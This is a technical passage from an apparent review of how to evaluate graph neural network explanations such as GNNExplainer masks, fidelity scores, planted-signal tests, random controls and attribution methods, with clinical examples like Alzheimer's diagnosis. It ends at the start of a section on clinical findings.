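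When the researchers measured probability instead of the logit, the interaction was still positive in 10 of 11 combinations, but the exception was a different dataset. Software usually stores an undirected edge as two directed ones, so removing one can leave the other in place. When the researchers removed both, the interaction was positive in all 11 combinations.

The tests of GNNExplainer are less conclusive. Di Mauro and colleagues ran PyG's version for 100 steps with five restarts per graph. Structural deletion and message blocking gave the same ranking measurably different logit scores in seven of the 11 combinations. Which score was larger varied: with GCN, blocking gave the larger score on Mutagenicity, and deletion did on Reddit threads. When they also learned a mask for structural deletion, each mask did better than the other on its matching test in only four combinations.

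Restarts on the same graph often produced weakly correlated rankings, and a separate pilot showed no reliable convergence even at 1,600 steps. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore call these results exploratory. The results show that the kind of removal can change a GNNExplainer mask's score, but not which version of the mask is better.

The datasets contain molecules, online discussions and synthetic graphs but no patient data, though the distinction between deletion and blocking still applies to clinical graphs. An analyst can use deletion to test what the model would predict if two patients had never been linked, and blocking to test how much one patient's data influence another's prediction while the links stay in place. If the clinical question doesn't settle the choice, the analyst should report both, along with the output measured, the target class and whether each removal affects one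 direction or both.

### A failed explanation in the two scores

*NuGraph2 with Explainability* (Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues, 2025), a particle physics study, shows what the scores look like when masks don't work. NuGraph2 is a GNN that classifies neutrino detector signals into five particle types. The study extended PyG's GNNExplainer to learn six edge masks together. Three cover the detector's three views of an event, and three cover the connections between those views and a set of shared nodes. A clinical model with several modalities might need a similar arrangement.

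For one misclassified event, the basic version had a Fidelity− of 0.960 and a Fidelity+ of 0.962, which give a characterization score of 0.08. Seven variants, which targeted particular particle types or only the correct or incorrect predictions, all had fidelity scores between 0.948 and 0.962. Removing the explanation changed the output almost completely, but keeping only the explanation changed it just as much, so the high Fidelity+ is misleading on its own.

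The edge scores were also nearly uniform, so the masks didn't single out any part of the event. Voetberg and colleagues attribute the failure to redundant edges. As evidence, they report that limiting each node to 12 edges, which removed about 13% of the edges in most graphs, reduced the network's accuracy only slightly. Dropping edges at random didn't work as well.

Redundancy could explain why no edge stood out, but it doesn't easily explain the fidelity scores. If other edges could replace the ones in the explanation, removing the explanation should have had little effect, which would have made Fidelity+ low. Distribution shift is a plausible alternative, because both masked graphs may have been too unusual for the network to process normally.

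The similarity of the two scores may have a simpler cause. If the researchers applied the masks as soft values and most of those values were near 0.5, the kept graph and the removed graph would have been almost the same, because most edges would have had about half their strength in both. An analyst who finds two high and nearly equal scores can test this by setting every mask value to 0.5 and running the model again. If the scores barely change, the learned mask has added nothing.

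## Testing against known answers and random controls

Nobody knows exactly what a trained model relies on, so fidelity scores can't be compared with a right answer. With synthetic data, researchers decide which inputs determine the outcome and can then check whether the explainer finds them. Random masks contain no information about the model, so they serve as a baseline for an uninformative explanation.

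### Planting a signal in patient data

A convenient method is to keep the features of real patients but replace their outcomes with new ones assigned by a rule. For the earlier model with a thousand genes and ten clinic measurements, the rule could use one gene and one memory score. Shuffling these two columns among the patients before assigning the outcomes removes their correlations with the other features. Otherwise, the model could learn to use a gene correlated with the chosen one, and an explainer that correctly identified that gene would be marked wrong.

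The rule determines whether the signal depends on both modalities. In the table, each of the two features is high or low, and half the patients are ill. The percentages are the best accuracy any model could reach. The second row assumes the healthy patients are spread evenly over the other three combinations.

| A patient is ill if | Gene alone | Memory score alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| the gene is high | 100% | 50% | 100% |
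| both are high | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| exactly one is high | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Only the third rule makes each feature useless without the other. It also shows why learning the modality gates separately can fail. If the analyst masks out the clinic measurements while learning the gene gate, and masks out the genes while learning the clinic gate, opening either gate doesn't help, so the size penalty closes both.

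BA-MultiShapes is the existing graph benchmark closest to this design. Di Mauro and colleagues describe it as a set of random graphs containing some combination of a house, a grid and a wheel, where a graph is positive if exactly two are present.

When the label depends on edges, the positive and negative graphs should otherwise differ as little as possible. Zhang and colleagues made two datasets of 750 graphs each, one with planted triangles and one with planted pentagons. They made each negative graph by generating a positive one and removing one random edge from each pattern. The two classes therefore have nearly the same size and density, which makes it harder for the model to predict the label from either.

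### Scoring what the explainer recovers

Accuracy is a poor score when the planted signal is small. With two planted features among 1,010, an explanation that selects nothing still scores 99.8% accuracy. For this reason, *Zorro* (2021) favours precision, the share of selected items that belong to the planted signal. Recall complements precision by measuring the share of the planted signal that the explainer selects.

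A signal that spans two modalities needs a stricter score than average recall, such as the percentage of patients whose explanation contains both planted features. An average recall of 50% could mean that the explainer finds both features in half of the patients and neither in the rest, or that it finds the memory score in every patient and the gene in none.

Chance recovery also differs between modalities. An explanation made up of five random genes and five random clinic measurements includes the planted memory score half of the time, the planted gene once in 200 times, and both once in 400 times.

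### Checking that the model uses the signal

The test is valid only if the trained model uses the planted signal. As *BAGEL* (2022) points out, this isn't always clear. The researcher can check it before running any explainer:

- The model should be accurate on new synthetic patients.
- Under the third rule, shuffling either planted feature among the test patients should reduce accuracy to about 50%.
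- Shuffling all the other features should leave accuracy almost unchanged.

Di Mauro and colleagues' synthetic task, Synth-Dist, shows why a model's accuracy matters when testing an explainer. Every graph contains two identical house patterns, and the label depends on whether they are close together or far apart, so counting them doesn't help. GIN's average accuracy was 0.62 with two layers and 1.00 with five. The two-layer network can't pass information far enough to measure the distance, so an explainer shouldn't be marked down for failing to highlight the path between the houses in that network.

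*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) argued that comparing explanations with planted answers can mislead because a model may solve the task in another way. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes their failure cases.

Suppose patients have one of two disease subtypes, each with its own planted pattern of brain connections. The model can learn to recognize only the second pattern and rely on its bias term, a constant added regardless of the input, to predict the first subtype whenever that pattern is absent. For a patient with the first subtype, the first pattern does not affect the prediction, so no explainer should find it.

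Redundant evidence causes a similar problem, because the model may need only part of the planted pattern. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found this in the house-shaped motif from the 2019 experiments. The square or the triangle inside the house alone led to the correct prediction nearly as often as the whole house. A house has six edges, so an explainer that returns only the triangle has a recall of 50%, even if the triangle is all the model uses.

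A good explainer can also fail because the GNN performs poorly, or because its architecture forces it to process other parts of the graph. Conversely, if the planted pattern always surrounds the target node, a method that picks the nearest edges will score well without using the model.

As a remedy, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes searching for the smallest motif that gives each trained GNN a confident prediction, and using that motif as the correct answer. This takes extra computation but makes the answer specific to the model. Faber and colleagues instead designed three new benchmarks called infection, community and saturation. In the infection task, a node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node, so the model needs the path between them.

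### What controlled benchmarks can still show

The critique limits what a planted test can show, but some failures still count against the explainer. If the checks confirm that the model relies only on the planted gene and memory score, an explainer that highlights other features is wrong.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced ShapeGGen, a graph generator designed to avoid the problems that Faber and colleagues identified. Leading explainers still failed on graphs where the correct explanation was large. This is a serious weakness for medical use, where a prediction may depend on hundreds of genes.

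Planted answers can also help validate other scores. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* ranked explainers by a combined score for necessity and sufficiency, and by how well they recovered known answers, on two synthetic datasets and one set of molecules. The two rankings were strongly correlated, which supports using the combined score when no answer is known. However, three datasets with small, clear patterns are limited evidence that the score will be reliable on patient data.

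Passing a planted test is weaker evidence than failing one, because an explainer that finds the planted signal may still miss real signals that are fainter or more complex. The result may also depend on the architecture. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* tested 12 explainers on eight architectures, partly because some architectures are easier to explain than others. The planted test should therefore use the same architecture as the clinical model.

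### Random edges against real explainers

In *Towards a Rigorous Theoretical Analysis and Evaluation of GNN Explanations*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared seven explainers with two random baselines, one of which scored edges at random. They measured unfaithfulness and instability, and lower is better for both. Unfaithfulness is the average difference between the model's outputs on the full and masked inputs, taken over a node and slightly altered copies of it. Instability is the distance between the explanations of a node and of an altered copy.

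Random edges had lower unfaithfulness on average than every explainer. They also had the lowest score on a graph of criminal defendants and on a set of molecules. On several other datasets, either GraphMASK, which learns which messages a network doesn't need, or GraphLIME, which fits a simpler model around one node, did better. GNNExplainer was within 0.003 of random edges on all eight node prediction datasets.

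This could mean that the explainers are bad, but the metric may also fail to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Unfaithfulness measures only sufficiency, and almost any edge mask is sufficient when a model relies mainly on a node's own features. Suppose a patient's features contribute 1.9 to the logit and the neighbours together contribute 0.1, with no negative contributions. The probability is 0.88 with every edge and 0.87 with none, so even the worst edge mask changes it by only about 0.01. A method that masks features could score worse simply because it masks something the model uses.

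Testing the metric on masks of known quality would help show whether a poor result comes from the metric or the explainer. *GInX-Eval* includes three such masks. Random assigns arbitrary scores, Truth uses the planted answer, and Inverse gives each edge a score of $1-w$, where $w$ is its score in the planted answer. If Truth doesn't beat Random on a model that uses the planted signal, the problem is in the metric. If Truth clearly beats Random but the explainer's mask doesn't, the problem is in the explainer.

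The 2021 results are therefore only weak evidence against GNNExplainer, but better evidence that an unfaithfulness score means little without a random control to compare it with.

The same problem later appeared in self-explainable GNNs, which select a subgraph and make the prediction from it. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) tested three such designs against random subgraphs. The classifiers often seemed more faithful to the random subgraphs than to their own explanations. According to the paper, faithfulness scores are also unreliable for a model that over-predicts the majority class.

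### Faithfulness scores that disagree

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, showed that most faithfulness scores work the same way, by changing part of the input and measuring how much the output changes. The scores differ in which input changes they allow, such as zeroing features, deleting every unselected edge or deleting a random few, and in how they measure the change in output.

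Azzolin and colleagues proved that, depending on the model and the graph, an explanation can score very well under one set of allowed changes to the graph and very badly under another. The proof isn't limited to one class of GNN, but their experiments used GNNs that select their own subgraph. On a synthetic dataset, LECI had the highest sufficiency when the changes included swapping in parts of other graphs, and GSAT had the highest when the only changes were edge deletions. These differences were small compared with the variation between training seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiments.

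Common necessity scores are also unaffected by irrelevant edges in an explanation. Suppose only one edge affects a patient's prediction. Fidelity+ is the same whether the explanation contains that edge alone or with nine useless ones, because removing the explanation deletes the important edge either way. The partial-removal version has the same flaw. If it deletes each edge with a probability of 0.3, it deletes the important one 30% of the time, however many others there are.

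Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges, set from the average graph size in the dataset. With one deletion, the chance of removing the important edge is one in two for a two-edge explanation and one in ten for a ten-edge explanation. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the partial-removal score rose only from 18 to 21, while the new score fell from 54 to 34.

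A third result covers only ordinary GNNs that are injective, meaning that different inputs always lead to different internal values. GIN can have this property. In such a network, changing any part of the computation graph changes the output at least slightly. An explanation is strictly faithful if changing anything outside it has no effect and changing anything inside it has some. Only the patient's entire computation graph (or the entire graph, in graph classification) meets this definition, and an explanation that includes everything reveals nothing about what the model learned. A useful mask for such a model can only be approximately faithful, so the analyst has to decide how large a change in the prediction is acceptable.

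### Explanations that score well without explaining

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, studied a more serious failure in self-explainable GNNs. In their example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node, and the correct label depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The part of the network that selects the explanation can count the red and blue nodes, then pass the classifier the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier then needs only that node's colour to predict the label.

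The accuracy is perfect, but the explanation is a green node that appears in every graph and has nothing to do with the label. Fidelity− is also perfect, because keeping only that node preserves the prediction. Deleting random edges doesn't expose the problem either, because the label depends on node counts.

The researchers then deliberately trained networks to produce misleading explanations, consisting of background pixels for digit images and punctuation for film reviews. GSAT's accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of GSAT's misleading explanations that each score rejected, so higher is better.

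| Dataset | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Fidelity−, partial removal | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coloured nodes | 12 | 15 | 11 | 49 |
| images of digits | 65 | 38 | 99 | 100 |
| molecules | 21 | 5 | 70 | 94 |
| film reviews | 51 | 19 | 14 | 62 |

EST, the extension sufficiency test, is the researchers' own score. It keeps the explanation $R$, adds back different parts of the original graph $G$, and records the largest change in the prediction $f$:

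$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. The experiments used 50 versions of each graph. In the example with coloured nodes, EST can expose the green node by adding back more blue nodes than red ones, which changes the prediction.

Because EST uses the largest change instead of the average, one unfamiliar combination of inputs can make it reject a faithful explanation. It also can't detect irrelevant parts in an explanation that contains everything relevant. GSAT, trained normally on film reviews, returned entire graphs as explanations, and EST rejected none of them.

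Misleading explanations also arose without deliberate manipulation. A self-explainable model called SMGNN classified 87% of the digits correctly while highlighting background pixels, and EST rejected over 99% of its explanations.

These results don't show that GNNExplainer produces the same kind of code. The selector and classifier have to learn such a code together during training, whereas GNNExplainer works on a model that is already trained. But analysts use the same fidelity formulas to score GNNExplainer masks, and the table shows how easily a useless explanation can score well.

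### Two proposals from 2026

Zhang and colleagues' out-of-distribution score, introduced earlier, rates an explainer by how well its explanations help a new GNN generalize to unfamiliar graphs. To discourage the new model from relying on nodes the explainer left out, its training loss includes the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_v\left(a_v\sum_c\nabla_v\log\hat y_c\right)^2$$

where $a_v$ is 1 for nodes outside the explanation and 0 for the rest, $\hat y_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $\nabla_v$ measures how strongly it responds to node $v$.

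The researchers first replaced explanations with correct answers taken from the planted patterns and from experts' annotations of molecules. This improved generalization, a useful positive control for the score. They tested post-hoc explainers on four ordinary GNN architectures.

AIM, a framework by Proszewska and Siddharth, combines ten measures. Two compare explanations with known answers where these exist, and three assess patterns that describe the whole model. The other five assess explanations of individual predictions for sufficiency, necessity, stability under small changes to nodes, stability under small changes to edges, and consistency across conditions such as random initializations. Proszewska and Siddharth omit sparsity, arguing that rewarding short explanations can favour those that leave out critical features.

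AIM converts importance scores into subgraphs so that researchers can compare explanations from different models. Its experiments cover inherently interpretable GNNs, mainly graph kernel networks, which compare parts of a graph with learned patterns, so they don't show how GNNExplainer masks would perform. A clinical study could still use AIM's list of properties to check which ones it hasn't tested.

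### A minimum set of controls

Four controls cover different ways in which a convincing mask can be wrong. The first two need no training.

| Control | What the analyst does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| random masks | scores random masks of the same size and with the same number of features from each modality | the real mask scores clearly better |
| randomized weights | replaces the trained weights with random ones and runs the explainer again | the mask changes by more than it does between restarts |
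| shuffled labels | assigns the outcomes to patients at random, then retrains and explains the model | accuracy falls to chance and the feature ranking changes |
| planted signal | replaces the outcomes with a known rule, then retrains and explains the model | the explainer finds the planted inputs |

Randomizing the weights tests whether the mask depends on what the model learned. Some overlap with the trained model's mask is normal, because an untrained GNN still passes messages along the patient's graph and its masks may favour nearby edges or features with large values. Suppose two GNNExplainer restarts on the trained model share 60% of their top ten features on average, and masks from the trained and randomized models share 55%. Most of the explanation then comes from the data and the graph rather than from training. The analyst should repeat the test with several sets of random weights.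 Fidelity alone cannot replace this test, because GNNExplainer can also find a mask that preserves an untrained network's output.

Shuffling the labels tests the link between the features and the disease. The analyst has to repeat every step that used the outcomes, including feature selection and graph construction. If accuracy on the test patients stays above chance over repeated shuffles, their labels have probably leaked into training. The masks from models trained on shuffled labels also show which features rank highly for other reasons, such as having a wide range of values. With 19 shuffles, a gene whose average mask value is higher in the real model than in every shuffled one has a p-value of 0.05. Among a thousand genes, about 50 would reach that level by chance, so naming individual genes requires more shuffles and a correction for multiple comparisons.

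The planted signal should be about as hard to learn as the real one. If the clinical model is 85% accurate, the researcher can reverse 15% of the planted outcomes at random, which limits the expected accuracy on equally noisy test data to 85%. The number of patients should match as well. A test with 10,000 synthetic patients and no noise would provide little evidence that an explainer can find two relevant features in a study of 200 people.

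## Other methods to run beside the masks

A GNNExplainer mask can pass all these controls and still leave out much of what a clinician wants to know. It doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction, doesn't divide the prediction among the inputs, and covers only one patient at a time. The table lists methods that can fill these gaps and the computation each needs for 200 patients and a model with 13 features in five modalities. For comparison, GNNExplainer needs 20,000 gradient computations at 100 steps per patient.

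| Question | Method | Work for 200 patients |
|---|---|---|
| How much did each input raise or lower the output? | saliency or relevance propagation | 200 backward passes |
| | Integrated Gradients with 50 points | 10,000 gradient computations |
| | Shapley values for the five modalities | 6,400 model runs |
| What did each feature and modality do for this patient? | replacing each in turn | 3,800 model runs |
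| Is a modality worth collecting? | removal with retraining | 30 trained models, with five seeds |
| What would change the prediction? | swapping in another patient's features | up to 2,800 model runs |
| How can one explain many predictions quickly? | PGExplainer | one explainer to train, then 200 runs |
| Can the model itself be readable? | additive graph network | one new model to train |

### Signed contributions

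Saliency is the gradient of the logit with respect to each feature. Its sign shows whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the logit, which a mask can't show. But the gradient describes only tiny changes. In the earlier example of a scan and a redundant blood marker, both gradients are zero. Sadeghi and colleagues also point out that gradients suit graphs poorly because graph inputs, such as the presence or absence of an edge, are often discrete and can't change slightly.

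Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients on the way from a baseline $x'$ to the patient's real values $x$. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, write the contribution of feature $i$ to the logit $f$ as

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x'+\tau(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\tau$$

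These contributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$. In the example, as both inputs go from absent to present, the logit rises from −3 to 3 over the first half of the path and stays there. The gradient for each input is therefore 6 in the first half and 0 in the second, so each input contributes 3.

Shapley values come from adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that each one causes:

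$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ have their real values. In the example, whichever input comes first adds 6 and the other adds nothing, so each input's average contribution is 3.

Exact Shapley values for five modalities take 32 model runs per patient, but for 1,010 features they would take $2^{1010}$. A common approximation, Kernel SHAP, fits a simple model to a sample of feature combinations. Sadeghi and colleagues used 100 samples per patient and warn that SHAP can take weeks on data with many features. The combinations also mix real values with baseline values, so many don't resemble any real patient.

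Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards. Each unit in the network passes its relevance $R_j$ to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the value of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from $i$ to $j$. Suppose a hidden value of 2 consists of +3 from the scan and −1 from the genes. If its relevance is 2, the scan receives 3 and the genes −1. In a GNN, the analyst can also follow the relevance along the edges to particular neighbours.

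Relevance propagation divides by the sum of the contributions, so its scores can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. If the scan contributes +3 and the genes contribute −2.9, a relevance of 0.5 becomes 15 for the scan and −14.5 for the genes. Implementations use special rules to prevent this, and different rules give different scores.

The table compares several methods on the scan and the blood marker, which together raise the logit by 6.

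| Method | Scan | Blood marker |
|---|---|---|
| saliency | 0 | 0 |
| replacing one input at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 3 |
| GNNExplainer mask with an entropy penalty | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also give different attributions. Suppose the logit is $gs^2$, where $g$ is a gene's activity and $s$ a scan measurement, both equal to 1 with a baseline of 0. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, but Integrated Gradients gives the gene 1/3 and the scan 2/3. Both pairs sum to 1, so completeness alone can't determine which is right.

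### Computing the integral exactly

Software normally approximates the integral by averaging gradients at a limited number of points, which adds its own error. With five evenly spaced points from 0.2 to 1, the gene in the last example gets 0.44 and the scan gets 0.88, which add up to 1.32 instead of 1.

Feng and colleagues remove this error by changing the model. Their network, PolyGIN, replaces the usual nonlinear function with $z+\theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is learned, so the logit is a polynomial in the features. Each block at most doubles the degree, so after $L$ blocks the logit has degree at most $2^L$ and its gradient at most $2^L-1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a method of numerical integration, uses $m$ well-chosen points to integrate polynomials of degree up to $2m-1$ exactly, so eight points are enough for four blocks. In the example above, two points, at about 0.21 and 0.79, give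 exactly 1/3 and 2/3.

The result is an exact Aumann–Shapley value, the continuous counterpart of a Shapley value, in which all the inputs increase together instead of being added one by one. On five benchmarks, PolyGIN's accuracy was within one percentage point of an ordinary GIN's, although on one dataset it trained for 800 epochs instead of 100.

An analyst can't apply the method to a hospital's existing model if that model uses ReLU (a common nonlinear function), attention or batch normalization. The method explains logits rather than probabilities, and features rather than edges. Exact integration doesn't make the baseline more appropriate. The experiments used a baseline of zero, which can be as misleading here as in a mask.

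### A patient-level account across modalities

*Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* (Tekkesinoglu and Pudas, 2024) presents a simpler method for doctors who diagnose Alzheimer's disease. The population graph contains 2,212 records with 13 features in five groups: demographics, cognitive tests, neuropsychological tests, MRI and biomarkers. The model classifies each record as healthy, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease.

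The method, which they call decomposition, removes something from the input and measures the change in the probability of the predicted class $y$:

$$\mathrm{Var}_i(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x\setminus T_i)$$

$T_i$ can be one feature or a whole modality. If removing the MRI features lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.65, MRI has a score of +0.15. A negative score would mean that the MRI features lowered the probability. The same formula applies to edges. Zeroing the weights of all edges to neighbours with Alzheimer's disease shows how much those neighbours affected the result. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas repeat the calculation for the second most probable diagnosis and show the two side by side.

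Compared with a mask, this method adds a sign and scores each modality directly, without summing mask values. It took 2.41 seconds per patient, compared with 52.3 seconds for SHAP with the whole training set as the baseline.

Replacing one modality at a time misses redundant modalities, as in the table above. The method also has a hidden baseline, because it marks a removed value as unknown and skips it, and skipping a number in a weighted sum is the same as setting it to zero.

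Tekkesinoglu and Pudas built the edges from the memory, language and executive function scores, which are also the cognitive features of each node. Removing those features leaves the edges in place, so the score for cognitive tests measures only their direct effect. Some participants have several records in the graph, so an influential neighbour may be the same person at another visit.

### The value of a whole modality

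Most of the studies that Sadeghi and colleagues reviewed measured a modality's importance by removing it, retraining the model on the rest and recording the drop in performance. Because the retrained model has learned to make the best of the remaining data, the drop measures what the modality adds to this dataset under this training procedure. A hospital deciding whether to pay for PET scans needs that information but, as with the earlier retraining tests, it doesn't show how much the original model relied on PET.

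The training procedure can itself have a large effect on performance. When Tekkesinoglu and Pudas trained their model on demographics and MRI alone, its average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 67.85%. Adding the cognitive and neuropsychological tests lowered it to 50.14%. A model can always give extra inputs no weight, so a drop this large probably comes from the training rather than from the tests themselves.

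Researchers should therefore tune and retrain each version with several seeds. Sadeghi and colleagues also recommend evaluating every combination of modalities. Five modalities have 31 combinations, so using five seeds for each means training 155 models. Some researchers whose work they reviewed removed one edge at a time from every patient's brain graph and retrained the model each time, which could take 4,005 models for a graph with 90 regions.

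Removal is harder to interpret when the removed features also determined the edges. Suppose researchers train four versions of a model, with and without PET in the node features and in the similarity measure behind the edges:

| Accuracy | Edges use PET | Edges ignore PET |
|---|---|---|
| PET in the node features | 84% | 81% |
| PET not in the node features | 83% | 74% |

If researchers remove PET from the node features but keep the old edges, PET seems to be worth one percentage point, because the edges still carry information from it. If they also rebuild the edges without PET, it seems to be worth ten, but the patients then have different neighbours too. Training all four versions, with and without PET in the features and in the edges, separates the two effects. Here, including PET in either the features or the edges can largely make up for leaving it out of the other.

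The Alzheimer's study has this problem. Its F1 score rose from 81.56% to 82.13% without the cognitive tests. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas don't state in the main text whether they rebuilt the edges, so the result doesn't show that the tests were useless.

### What would change the prediction

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that leads the model to predict a different class:

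$$\min_{x'} d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x')\neq f(x)$$

where $f$ is now the predicted class and $d$ measures the size of the change. For example, the prediction for a patient might switch to "no progression" if the memory score were three points higher. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* pairs counterfactual explanations with necessity.

Chaidos, Dimitriou and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Graph Neural Networks in Patient Outcome Prediction*, developed a method for patient similarity networks, which are population graphs whose edges combine several kinds of clinical and molecular data. The method uses the GNN's embeddings to find the most similar patient for whom the model predicts the other class. It then copies that patient's features into the original patient's record one by one until the prediction changes, and the copied features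 serve as the explanation. Each copied value is possible because it comes from a real person, but the resulting combination of values may be impossible.

The order of copying largely determines the explanation. Chaidos and colleagues tested three orders on 300 synthetic patients with 150 features, of which 15 were relevant, so random selection would have a precision of 10%. Copying the features with the largest differences first had a precision of 12%. Ranking them by their importance in a random forest, a separate model trained on the same data, raised precision to 61%, compared with 57% for GNNExplainer. Much of the success therefore comes from the random forest, which describes the data and not the GNN.

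The copied set also may not be the smallest one, since an early swap can turn out to be unnecessary. The analyst can restore the original values one at a time and check whether the new prediction stays the same. This matters because the sets can be long. In a dataset of 351 people with and without Alzheimer's disease, even the order that needed the fewest changes altered about 86 of 600 features on average.

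For 8% to 14% of patients in that dataset, copying every feature didn't change the prediction. Chaidos and colleagues attribute this to the edges, which stay fixed while the features change, so the altered patient has one person's molecular data and another person's neighbours. They suggest changing the edges too. Even then, the result would describe how to change the model's output, not how to treat the patient.

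### Many predictions at once

PGExplainer trains one small neural network to produce edge masks for many cases. The network takes the GNN's embeddings of the nodes at each end of an edge and computes a score $\omega_{ij}$. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks (2022)* gives the formula that turns this score into a mask value during training:

$$e_{ij}=\sigma\left(\frac{\omega_{ij}+\log u-\log(1-u)}{\tau}\right)$$

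The random number $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the values are to 0 or 1. For an edge with a score of 1, a draw of $u=0.5$ gives 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and more than 0.999 at 0.1. A draw of $u=0.2$ gives 0.40 and 0.02 at the same two temperatures. The loss combines cross-entropy with a size penalty, much like GNNExplainer's.

After training, the explainer network can explain a new patient without another optimization. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network (2020)* reports tests in which accuracy on new cases rose and varied less as the number of training cases grew. To check whether explanations change between restarts, however, the analyst has to retrain the explainer, because rerunning the trained one only repeats its errors.

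PGExplainer's main limitation for multimodal models is that it masks only edges, as *Probing GNN Explainers (2021)* points out. If the scan, genes and test scores are all node features, it can't rank them. Like GNNExplainer, it treats edges as independent. An explainer network trained on one hospital's patients may produce poor masks for another's.

### Models built to be readable

Instead of explaining an opaque model, developers can train one whose parts they can plot. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, give each feature $k$ its own learned curve $f_k$ and use a single learned function $\rho$ for distance in the graph. The contribution of feature $k$ to the logit of node $i$ is

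$$[h_i]_k=\sum_j \frac{1}{\#\mathrm{dist}_i(j,i)}\;\rho\left(\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{dist}(j,i)}\right) f_k([x_j]_k)$$

where $\mathrm{dist}(j,i)$ is the number of steps between two nodes and $\#\mathrm{dist}_i(j,i)$ is the number of nodes at that distance. The logit is the sum over all features.

Suppose $\rho$ is 1 for the patient and 0.5 for direct neighbours. The curve for hippocampal volume gives 1.2 for the patient and 0.6 and 0.2 for the two neighbours. The feature then adds $1.2+0.5\times(0.6+0.2)/2=1.4$ to the logit, including 0.15 and 0.05 from the neighbours. These contributions are exact and signed, and can be computed without a baseline or mask.

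The model ranked first or second among seven models on nine of 13 tasks, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. GIN scored 69.4% at predicting whether molecules cause mutations, compared with 81.8% in Feng and colleagues' test on what appears to be the same dataset.

Because the model only adds its curves together, it can't represent interactions between features. It couldn't learn the earlier rule that a patient is ill if exactly one of a gene and a memory score is high. It also counts steps between nodes and ignores edge weights, which would discard much of the information in a dense brain graph.

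Different curves can also produce the same predictions. If two features are identical, contributions of $5x_1$ and $-4x_2$ give the same total as $x_1$ alone, but the first version suggests two strong opposing effects. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) reduce such cancellation by penalizing correlations between the contributions. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) object that the penalized model still has to choose arbitrarily between identical features. In their simulated data, two additive models that differed in one of their three inputs had nearly equal errors (0.528 and 0.539), although only one model used the inputs that directly affected the outcome.

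Built-in explanations therefore need the same tests as masks. Vlas (2026), in *Evaluating Graph Neural Additive Networks for Multi-Label Node Classification*, trained the additive network on three splits of two datasets. On a network of co-authors, the ten most important features were the same on all three splits. Setting them to zero lowered average precision, a measure of ranking quality, by 0.399, compared with 0.016 for ten random features. On a protein network with 32 features, the top-10 lists from two splits shared about five features, compared with about three expected by chance, and removing the top ten lowered average precision no more than removing random ones. Each explanation described its own model exactly, but the models trained on the protein network had learned little that was consistent across splits.

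Self-explaining GNNs that select a subgraph can fail worse, as in the coloured-node example from Azzolin and colleagues described earlier. Even a correct minimal explanation may be unfaithful, since *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that some tasks have minimal explanations with a faithfulness of zero.

### When several methods agree

Agreement between methods is weak evidence if they share a flaw. In the earlier example of a tumour that has lost a gene, a multiplicative mask misses the gene because its value is already 0. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x_i-x_i'=0$, and Shapley values and one-at-a-time replacement compare two identical inputs. All four methods therefore give the gene no importance, even if the prediction depends entirely on it. Repeating one of them with values from other patients as the baseline would reveal the error.

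He, Rafiey and colleagues proved that GNNExplainer's masks follow the signs of the gradients in simple models. In those models, a mask that matches saliency adds little independent support, because both depend on the gradients.

Tekkesinoglu and Pudas found correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 between their scores and SHAP's. A high correlation is unsurprising because both methods replace features in the same trained model and measure the change in its output, but it does suggest that their faster method is an adequate substitute for SHAP on this model. However, if both methods leave the edges unchanged, they can agree closely while both missing how the cognitive tests affect which patients are neighbours.

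## What clinical and biomedical studies found

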